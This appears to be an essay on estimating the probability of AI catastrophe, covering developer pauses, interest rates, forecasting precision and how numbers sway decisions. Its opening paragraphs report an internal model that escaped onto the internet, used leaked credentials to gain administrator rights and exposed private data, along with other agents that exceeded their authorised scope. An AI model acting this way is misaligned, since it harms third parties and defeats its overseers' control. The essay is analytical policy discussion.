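At first sight, OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence that a developer acts on fear of catastrophe. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training of its most advanced models for about two weeks in August. Altman then told Fortune that OpenAI had paused training its most powerful models until it could make a case that continuing was safe. OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* reports both pauses and Altman's clarification that "slow down" does not mean "stop". Later in September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

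But OpenAI had a more ordinary reason to pause. In the July incident, one of its internal models got onto the internet, found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials, gained administrator rights and copied private data into a public dataset. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents out of control. Any company whose product breaks into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps prosecutors. Suppose a pause costs $100 million and another incident would cost $1 billion. If the pause prevents the incident, it is worth the money whenever another one is at least 10% likely, and a manager who put the risk of extinction at zero would still order it. The pauses therefore set a lower limit on the probability OpenAI assigned to further break-ins, but they are very little evidence of how likely it considers extinction.

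OpenAI's share sale is ambiguous in the same way. Altman said that the state of AI safety made 2026 the wrong time to go public. But the company had reportedly been considering a delay since June, when shares in Musk's SpaceX were falling after their debut. Altman also told Shontell that he would have no trouble standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. Amodei has likewise promised to stop if he ever comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. We can't learn much from either promise until the man who made it says how high the risk would have to be, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect Amodei to notice when it was time to stop.

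Employees' choices are easier to interpret because employees personally bear the consequences. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September over the danger of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* then reported that one of his colleagues put the danger above 10%. Coxon and the colleague, who had not resigned, may well have agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether one more careful researcher at Anthropic increases or reduces it, so their different choices don't show that Coxon was much more worried. According to Amodei, Coxon himself called Anthropic the most responsible company in the field. Employees who only sign an open letter asking for a slowdown give up less than Coxon did, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they believe.

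### Governments that give no number

President Trump rejected the coordinated AI slowdown that Amodei had proposed, apparently because he thought it would mean losing to China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, and he said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Suppose a slowdown would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 5 points but raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 points. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, anyone who counts a Chinese victory as a loss of more than 25 units should refuse the slowdown, whether the risk would fall from 50% to 45% or from 5% to zero. Amodei shares part of this concern about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to prevent that. The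 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's development. If American officials expected that reaction, they had a further reason to think a slowdown would seriously disadvantage them, which makes their refusal weaker evidence that they consider AI safe.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that nobody can enforce in court. Amodei says that the steps it recommends are similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord places almost no burden on the government, so it is better than doing nothing at nearly any probability of danger, and we learn nothing new from the signing. The choice of a voluntary accord over a binding law is more informative. If a law would add 3 units of burden and remove a further tenth of the risk, preferring the accord makes sense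 only when the risk is below 30%. If the law would remove a further half, the limit falls to 6%. An official who thinks that such laws don't work could prefer the accord at any probability.

Some members of Congress want much more than either. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Someone who thinks the danger is likely could support such a ban, but so could someone who thinks it unlikely and either expects few benefits from superintelligence or believes nobody has the right to build it. When Congress declines to pass a bill, the result may not reflect any probability, for the reasons that apply to any coalition.

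The European Union's AI Act is binding and lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act also covers matters such as copyright and transparency, so a legislator who thought catastrophe impossible could still have voted for these powers. If the Commission used them against a developer because of a catastrophic risk, that would reveal more about its implicit odds, since the decision would have a definite downside and an obvious alternative.

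Britain's spending on what is now its AI Security Institute gives a clearer figure, though it is weak evidence. In 2023 the government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so losing the population of about 69 million would come to £138 trillion. The money was therefore well spent if it lowered the risk of that loss by at least 1 in 1.4 million. We can't safely infer that ministers expected even that reduction, because the institute also studies cyberattacks and other dangers that would justify some of its budget. The modest sum also doesn't show that ministers think the risk is small, since they may doubt that spending ten times as much would reduce it further.

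### What do interest rates imply?

Investors have money at stake and don't have to win elections. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and many will want to borrow and spend now. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Either expectation would make lenders harder to find and push real rates up. Chow and his co-authors concluded from low long-term real rates that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether enriching or deadly, in the next few decades.

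The formula behind the argument descends from Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. In a simple version, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + *m* + η*g*,

where ρ is how impatient people are, *m* is the annual chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1%, η at 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.5%. If everyone became certain of growth of 15% a year, the level in the MacAskill bet, it would be 16%.

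A fear of extinction has a smaller effect, and we can work out how much each of the stated probabilities would add.

| What investors believe | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 25% chance of extinction within 10 years | 2.9 percentage points |
| 10% chance within 10 years | 1.1 points |
| 3% chance by 2100 (the median expert) | 0.04 points |
| 0.38% chance by 2100 (the median superforecaster) | 0.005 points |

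Low rates are therefore evidence that investors as a group don't share a very high near-term estimate. We can't use them to choose between the expert's estimate and the superforecaster's, because the difference between the rates those estimates imply is smaller than the bond market's ordinary daily movements.

The test has other weaknesses. Interest rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and, recently, technology companies' heavy investment in data centres, which could push rates up even if nobody expected utopia or extinction. If people did expect one of them, we couldn't tell from a high rate which it was. Rapid growth may not raise rates much if most of the gains go to a few people while everyone else saves more for fear of losing their job.

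Markets are also worse at correcting mistakes about extinction risk than mistakes about growth. An investor who foresees a boom early can bet against long-term bonds and profit when the rest of the market catches up. The same bet pays off for an investor who foresees extinction only if other people become frightened before it happens. Otherwise she can only borrow and spend, and like the pessimists Caplan complained about, she may not want to.

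Later work has looked at changes in rates instead of their level, which removes some other influences. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, that means investors came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of extinction, or both. This is an odd response to better AI, and hard to reconcile with investors becoming more worried about catastrophe with each new model.

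## Does having to give a number improve the judgement?

Amodei has stopped giving a probability of disaster, and Altman declines to give one. If they had to give a figure, they might think about the risk more carefully, or they might only attach a precise number to a vague hunch. Most of the evidence on the value of exact figures comes from forecasts about world politics.

### What rounding costs

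In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 of the forecasts, made by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, and made them vaguer by dividing the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Using two bins imitates writing only "we judge that", using three imitates low, moderate and high confidence, and using seven imitates a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". A forecast of 98% becomes about 93% with seven bins, 83% with three and 75% with two.

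They measured accuracy by the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 98% has an error of 0.0004, and a forecast of 75% has an error of 0.0625. The table gives the average increase in error from rounding.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
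| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with, and partly because a few questions raise the averages. With two bins, the median increase in their errors was 142%. Still, rounding lost information from every group, and the most from the best forecasters. Rounding to seven bins increased most people's errors very little, and rounding to the phrases US intelligence analysts now use, which have narrower bins at the two ends, increased errors by 0.7% on average.

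Friedman and colleagues also found that practice, teamwork and an hour's training in probability were all associated with finer distinctions between probabilities. Education and numeracy made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. An official therefore can't easily justify withholding a probability by saying she is bad with numbers.

Everyone in the tournament gave a number, and the study compares each number with a rounded version of itself. It therefore shows that the numbers contained information, but not whether having to give them improved anyone's thinking. Testing that would mean asking some people for numbers and others for words, and nobody scoring the answers could tell whether "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%.

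*Predictive Credit* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of requiring a prediction, though on AI models instead of people. The models proposed scientific experiments, and some had to fill in a card stating what they expected to find. None of the 60 proposals written without the card contained a complete prediction, compared with 59 of 60 written with it. The models predicted the direction of the result correctly 59.6% of the time when they volunteered a prediction and 57.6% when they had to give one. The ranges they gave on the cards should have contained the true result 80% of the time but did so only 56% of the time. Requiring a prediction produced commitments without improving the judgement behind them, although the comparison may slightly understate the card's benefit, because models that could choose whether to predict may have done so only when the question was easy. *Multi-Estimate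 Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for several estimates doesn't reliably reduce models' biases either.

### Small probabilities and distant events

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Rounding reduced accuracy about as much on the longer questions as on the shorter ones, but none of the questions ran for decades, and the organisers chose only questions whose outcome a judge could later record. Someone who has learned from hundreds of such outcomes to distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% one may not be able to do the same for extinction from AI.

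The results are also weakest for small probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues replaced all forecasts between 0% and 14% with about 7%, the superforecasters' error rose by an average of 86%, but the median error among all forecasters fell slightly. Under a second scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the median score among all forecasters by 7.5%. Overconfidence probably explains the improvement. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that people in the same tournament were overconfident by about 3%, mainly in their most confident forecasts.

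The minister's choice between Permit and License depends on this part of the scale, since the two options tie at 5.9%. The seven-bin scale would round the median superforecaster's 0.38%, the median expert's 3% and a pessimist's 10% to the same 7%, which would favor License in all three cases. This rounding would discard useful information if the minister could tell 3% from 10% as reliably as a superforecaster can when forecasting a few months ahead. If she can't, the extra detail in her answer may be mostly noise.

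### Answers that come from the question

People asked about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, say "50%" surprisingly often. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess of 50% answers to surveys in which people had to come up with a number themselves. Some of them used "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of having no idea. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with listed options. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2011), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, suspected that people with little education or numeracy were especially likely to mean "I don't know" by 50%, and examined whether it helps to ask people if that is what they mean.

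Suppose ten officials must state a probability of danger from AI. Eight say 3%, and two who have no idea say 50%. The average is 12.4%, which favours License, although every official with an opinion favours Permit. The median is still 3%, which is one reason to report medians. Alexander's rule that total uncertainty means 50% would make this distortion harder to detect, because people with no idea who followed it would give the answer that survey researchers try to filter out.

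The wording of a question can matter far more than this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

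In the three-option example, Permit is the best choice whether the risk is 2% or 1 in 30 million. But whether to spend $300 billion to protect Americans from AI depends on which figure is right. That spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 15,000. It is therefore justified at 2% if it removes a third of a percent of the risk, but not at 1 in 30 million, even if it removes all of it.

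The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the odds or the examples had more effect. Percentages may suggest numbers from 1 to 99, and a list that includes lightning and presidents suggests very small ones. A better test would show some people the same examples written as percentages, and give others odds with only common events as examples. Neither survey shows which answer was closer to what these people believed, and many of them may have had no settled belief.

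One of the institute's employees expected the change of format to sway experts and superforecasters less, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the change lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median of 3% for AI would become about 1 in 33,000, which is also too low to justify the $300 billion.

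### Betting with one probability or a range

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person must have a single probability. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis left that question aside and tested whether players make more money betting with a single probability or with a set of them. They programmed one player with a single probability and others with sets, and had them all bet on the same tosses of a coin whose bias the players didn't know.

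In each game, the players saw four new tosses and then a randomly chosen price between 0 and 1. They could bet on heads at that price, bet on tails at 1 minus the price, or abstain. Each test ran for 1,000 games, and the players remembered every toss they had seen. The researchers tried coins that landed heads 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. The precise player began by treating every bias as equally likely and always took the bet with the highest expected gain. The other players used nine decision rules.

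The precise player made the most money on average across all the coins. It was consistently ahead with the most biased coins, and no other player beat it with the rest. It was also best at avoiding an overall loss, which is surprising because people often recommend ranges as the cautious choice.

The first game shows why. If all four tosses land heads, the precise player's probability for heads rises from 50% to 83%, so it bets on heads at a price of 0.60. Another player might start with a range of 10% to 90%, held about as firmly as if it had seen ten tosses. Its range becomes 36% to 93%, and under a cautious rule it abstains. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the bet gains 0.30 on average. In the simulation, players that abstained missed many gains like this one and had less to offset their later losses.

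The coin had a fixed chance of landing heads, and the players learned more about it in every game. The precise player's initial 50% had no better basis than Alexander's, but the player could start correcting it after four tosses. A minister who starts at 50% for danger from AI has no comparable series of outcomes to learn from, and could act on the wrong figure for decades. Across the five biases, the coin also lands on each side equally often, whereas nobody knows how often technologies like AI prove dangerous. Radzvilas and colleagues don't claim that their result refutes the use of ranges. They accept that players with narrower ranges would do better, though those ranges would represent the players' ignorance less faithfully.

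### Can anyone keep score?

Molly Hickman, who helped write up the XPT and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued against Narayanan and Kapoor that numbers let people compare views, notice when a view changes and check who turns out to be right. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. In January, President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility", a phrase that could describe any of the three figures.

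In another of her examples, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their catastrophe estimate to 1 in 1,000. The second, who had thought the attack 80% likely, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Their numbers show that they disagreed about cyberattacks, which they could have discussed, and partly settled, much earlier.

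The example supports Hickman in a way she may not have intended, because the first person's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, already puts the total risk at 1 in 100,000, ten times this person's original figure. Nobody could have found the mistake if this person had only called the risk "negligible".

Her argument about checking who is right depends on outcomes arriving in time. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* appeared, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, and superforecasters were further off. This is a reason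 to trust superforecasters a little less on AI. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought extinction was.

Having to give a number may not make people much more careful if they don't expect it to be scored. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, barely changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because the risk of an embarrassing result was so remote. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

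As a substitute, the organisers asked people to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps the people who best understood the other side's arguments were right to give lower estimates. But the test rewards agreement with the crowd as well as understanding, because anyone who assumes that others think as they do will guess badly if their own view is unusual. In this tournament, the unusual views were mostly the high ones.

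A forecast can be scored even if the forecaster didn't give a number. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a way to assign probabilities to forecasts made in words, and applies it to fourteen documents on complex political subjects. As with numerical forecasts, scoring them this way requires a known outcome.

### A point, a range or a threshold

A committee that asks the minister to "give a number" could be asking for her single best estimate, asking for a range, or asking only whether she thinks the danger is above 5.9%.

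A single estimate is the easiest to compare and score, but people asked for one tend to give "fifty-fifty" or another convenient figure. In the geopolitical tournament, about half of all forecasts were multiples of 10% and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. A minister with the same habit will say 5% or 10%, so her choice between Permit and License will depend partly on rounding. The resulting loss is small. If her considered view is 7% and she rounds it to 5%, she chooses Permit, and her expected loss is only 0.76 higher than with License. If the question's format leads her to say 5% when she would otherwise have said 30%, it is 16.4 higher. A committee should therefore worry more about large distortions from the wording than about small rounding errors.

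Asking for a range lets her admit how little she knows, but it also lets her avoid the question, since a range of 1% to 40% is hard to fault and leaves both Permit and License open. Her range could also be too narrow. If she says 1% to 4% because she has heard those figures most often, she rules out License with confidence that may be unjustified. The committee may also defeat the purpose of asking for a range by using only its midpoint.

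Forecasters have the least to do when they only have to say whether a probability is above or below a threshold. In October 2005, public health experts put the chance that bird flu would start to spread efficiently between people at around 10%. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that this was plenty of reason for concern, given an expected death rate of 15% among those infected. A chance of 5% or 20% would have been too, so the experts could have given useful advice without settling on a figure. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) describes a plan to use comparisons of this kind for very small probabilities, by asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike.

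But a threshold question gives the person answering a number, and the survey of graduates shows how much the numbers in a question may influence the reply. A minister who already wants License can also say "above" to get it, without having thought about the danger at all. And because someone who puts the probability at 6% gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 60%, the committee has to ask again if the cost of licensing changes and the cut-off moves.

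## What do explicit numbers do to the decisions that rest on them?

A minister who asks her advisers how dangerous AI is will often get an answer such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility". To choose between Permit and License, she has to decide whether that means a probability above or below 5.9%, and her advisers may have meant something else.

### How likely is a "serious possibility"?

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that when Kent asked members of the Board of National Estimates, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. If the phrase had described danger from AI, a reader who took it to mean 20% would choose License in the three-option example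 and one who took it to mean 65% would choose Ban, though both would think they agreed about the danger.

Intelligence agencies have tried to fix the problem with official lists of terms. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes several. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's system has 34 terms, and its analysts were told in a 2015 memorandum that the agency did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. On the seven-phrase list from "remote" to "almost certain", "remote" has a midpoint of 7%. But for a figure closer to ordinary usage, Friedman and his co-authors put "remote" at 3%, which an earlier study had given for "almost never". A minister who reads "remote" as 3% will choose Permit, and one who uses the list's midpoint will choose License.

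Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, drew up lists of probability terms based on evidence about what people take the words to mean. Readers understood these lists better than the ones then used by the US National Intelligence Council, British Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel. Even in a good list, each term still covers a wide range of probabilities, and a busy minister may never look at the list.

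### Do numbers make officials rash?

Many intelligence officers prefer words because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and that officials will take risks they would otherwise avoid. Friedman and colleagues tested this concern on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, mostly officers around the rank of colonel, and on 1,458 people recruited online.

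Participants read about a proposed operation and rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported it and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. Half saw the probabilities as words and half as percentages. In one version of a hostage rescue scenario, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in a certain compound, and special forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive if they were there. There was an "even chance" (50%) that American soldiers would be hurt or killed. Other scenarios concerned a drone strike and help for a foreign army. Some versions gave more favourable odds than others.

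| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support when probabilities were percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three, with varying odds | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials | The hostage rescue above | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three, with varying odds | −0.45 |

Percentages did not make any group keener to act. The 199 officials also became more willing to wait, with their average rating rising from 3.14 to 4.11. But the evidence that percentages make officials more cautious comes almost entirely from one scenario, a version of the hostage rescue. The first group's support for it fell by 0.92, while its support for the drone strike and the foreign aid hardly changed.

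The arithmetic of the rescue may explain the difference. "Likely" and "very likely" sound encouraging together, but 65% of 80% is only 52%, and the briefing warned that the hostages would almost certainly die if the raid failed. Readers can do that multiplication only if they are given percentages. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risk or from a reluctance to act on numbers. Participants who saw percentages were no less confident in their decisions, so confusion seems an unlikely cause.

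Both versions of the briefing included a warning that the estimates were subjective and the information incomplete. A percentage without that warning might look more scientific, and the experiment didn't test how officials would react to one. The added caution applied to whatever action had been proposed. If the minister is considering a ban on AI, the same effect would make her less willing to ban it and more willing to wait, while developers carried on.

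Switching to numbers can also change the estimates the minister receives. In the study's other experiment, officials who had to estimate probabilities as percentages gave more extreme and less accurate answers than those who chose from seven phrases. This problem may be easy to reduce, since Friedman (2025) reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of training significantly improved how well national security officials judged uncertainty.

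### The pull of whatever has a number

Each version of the hostage briefing gave its probabilities either all as percentages or all in words. Government reports usually mix numbers and words. For example, an analysis of an AI law might give the cost of compliance to the nearest million dollars but say only that the law would "help to reduce serious risks".

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, on choices that mix numerical and non-numerical information. In nearly all of them, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers described one respect, chosen at random, with numbers and the other with words, symbols or bars.

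One experiment asked 2,000 people which of two engineers to promote. The first had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying. The second had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. When participants saw words instead of numbers, the researchers told them exactly what the words meant, for example that "likely" meant 70%.

| Likelihoods given as numbers | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
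|---|---|
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Only advancing | 44.2% |
| Only staying | 21.8% |

All participants had the same information, but the share who chose the first engineer was twice as large when one likelihood was given as a number as when the other was. The share did not differ significantly between participants who saw numbers for both likelihoods and those who saw numbers for neither. Across the eight main experiments, the gap between the two versions with only one number ranged from about 9 to 30 percentage points. The gap appeared when participants chose where a real donation would go and when they hired a worker whose quiz score would determine their own bonus. In the hiring experiment, those who saw the less useful test score as a number earned 6% less.

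Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation* and attribute much of it to how easily people can compare numbers. Anyone can see that 75 out of 100 is better than 25 out of 100, and by how much. When the researchers replaced these scores with 51 out of 68 and 23 out of 92, the same fractions, participants no longer favoured the attribute given in numbers. Participants did not seem to infer that an attribute mattered more because someone had measured it. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, while skill with numbers made no clear difference. Finance ministries may therefore be especially susceptible, since they presumably employ many people who are comfortable with numbers.

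None of the experiments involved a catastrophe, and most participants were members of the public who spent two or three minutes on a survey. A cabinet would have more time to notice the problem. But if officials behave at all similarly, a report that counts only the costs of an AI law will push them towards Permit.

In the three-option example, suppose the report gives License's cost as a number, 4, but describes the loss of 68 that License could prevent only as "serious harm". Suppose an official therefore gives the harm half the weight she would give it on reflection. She will then prefer License to Permit only if the probability of harm is above 4/34, or 11.8%, instead of 4/68, or 5.9%. If she thinks the probability is 8%, she will choose Permit, although on reflection she would favour License.

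The reverse could also happen. A campaigner tells a committee that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the industry's witnesses reply that a ban would delay medical research and restrict people's freedom. Because only the danger has a number, the committee may lean towards Ban more than its members' values justify.

Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* suggests that a presenter who can't quantify one side should stress how large it is. That is reasonable for a doctor describing quality of life to a patient, but an official weighing a possible extinction would have to decide how much to stress it, which is the question she was trying to settle. The promotion experiment suggests that it is safer to put both sides in the same form. An agency that can't estimate a law's benefit could at least describe the cost in general terms too, or give the benefit a rough number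 and say how rough it is.

### Too many numbers before the Abbottabad raid

The advisers who briefed President Obama on Osama bin Laden's hiding place in 2011 gave him numerical probabilities, which he found unhelpful. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the head of the CIA team thought there was a 95% chance that bin Laden was living in the compound at Abbottabad. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, said 60%. Most of the others put it at about 80%, and a few put it as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even.

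Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that anyone who acts on a range like this is using a single figure, stated or not. If one urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%, and you win a prize for drawing red from an urn picked at random, your chance of winning is 60%. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the chance were 60%. To arrive at 50%, he would have to give the lower estimate three-quarters of the weight. In an NPR interview carried by the member station WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama, by treating the odds as a coin flip, had in effect given the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

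The urn example is simpler than Obama's case because the urn is picked at random, so each has a known chance of one half. Nobody knew the chance that Morell's reading of the evidence was better than the team leader's. Defenders of imprecise probability would say that Obama was entitled not to assign exact weights to the estimates. But from the percentages alone he could learn only that his advisers disagreed, and they could have told him which estimates they trusted most and why.

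The confusion may not have changed the outcome. Obama ordered the raid at what he considered even odds, so he would presumably have ordered it at 80% as well. The confusion could have mattered more in deciding whether to wait for better intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts give one estimate and then say separately how far it might move with more information.

A similar statement would help the minister. Suppose two agencies each put the danger from AI at 5%, and each could study it for another year. The first expects its estimate to move to 4% or 6%, with equal chances. The second expects its estimate to move to 1% or 20%. With the original losses, the first study would reduce the minister's expected loss by 0.04 and the second by about 2. If a study costs 1, she should pay for only the second, even though both agencies' current estimates are the same.

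### Does a number lend false authority?

A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a report by the US intelligence agencies, explained that exact numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that forecasts of extinction from AI make guesses look like evidence.

Advocates of explicit numbers usually argue that vague words hide the assumption that matters most, so nobody can challenge it. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan and said that this offered "the best prospect for success". He did not say how good the prospect was. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 60% might well have been worth the lives and money, but raising it from 10% to 15% might not. Without an estimate, even someone who agreed that more troops were better than fewer could not tell whether the improvement justified sending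 them.

The experiments found no sign that percentages make officials reckless, which was the main fear in the intelligence agencies, but they do suggest that a number gains influence when the considerations against it aren't quantified. The objection that numbers carry false authority is therefore strongest against a lone probability of doom, quoted without the cost of any policy that might reduce it. The objection is much weaker against an analysis that puts numbers on the losses, the probability and the policy's effect, because a critic can change one of them and see whether the answer changes.

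Replacing a single figure with a range does little to reduce quantification fixation, the tendency to give more weight to information expressed as numbers. Chang and colleagues still found it when they gave a restaurant's price as $25 to $45 instead of $35, and a student's grade as 93% to 97%.

### What could an agency publish?

Suppose an agency has to explain its view of the danger from AI to the minister and the public.

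| What the agency publishes | Example | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A point estimate | 5% | How much evidence there is, and how far the agency's experts disagree |
| A range | 1% to 10% | Which part of the range the agency relied on |
| A break-even threshold, with the evidence on each side | License beats Permit above 5.9% | Whether the agency thinks the danger is above 5.9% |
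| Strength of evidence for danger, against it, and neither | 1%, 49% and 50% | How to get from these figures to a decision |
| An account of what officials understand | The argument for safety, its simplifications and its gaps | How likely danger is |

A break-even threshold might offset the influence of the costs by giving the benefit side a number too, though Chang and colleagues did not test this. But once readers have 5.9% to quote, they may forget that it depends on the agency's view of the losses, or mistake it for an estimate of the danger. If the evidence on each side is in words, readers may also pay more attention to the threshold than to the evidence they need to compare with it.

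*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposes reporting the strength of the evidence. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star on six sides, so the strength of your evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. The three unseen sides could also have stars, which would make four in total, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

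Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show what experts disagree about. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both estimates are consistent with giving the evidence for catastrophe a strength of 0.05%. The sceptics would then give the evidence against it a strength of about 50%, and the concerned group only 0.15%. Policymakers who knew this could stop arguing about the evidence for catastrophe and examine the evidence against it.

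The extra figures don't determine which option the minister should choose. In the table's example, Belief in danger is 1% and Plausibility is 51%, and each of the three options is best somewhere in that range. Lohn converts such answers into a probability by dividing the evidence for danger by all the evidence, which gives 1/50, or 2%, so Permit is best. If we instead split the ignorance evenly between danger and safety, we get 26%, so License is best. But the even split relies on the principle of indifference again and has that principle's usual problems.

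Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and says he aims to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. He also expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so encourage stronger policies. Research on quantification fixation gives reason to worry about this, since a newspaper could report that a catastrophe is 51% plausible and leave out the rest.

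*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that a safety document can look coherent even though nobody who relies on it understands it. Developers use these long documents to justify releasing a model, and they write them under time pressure and increasingly with the help of AI.

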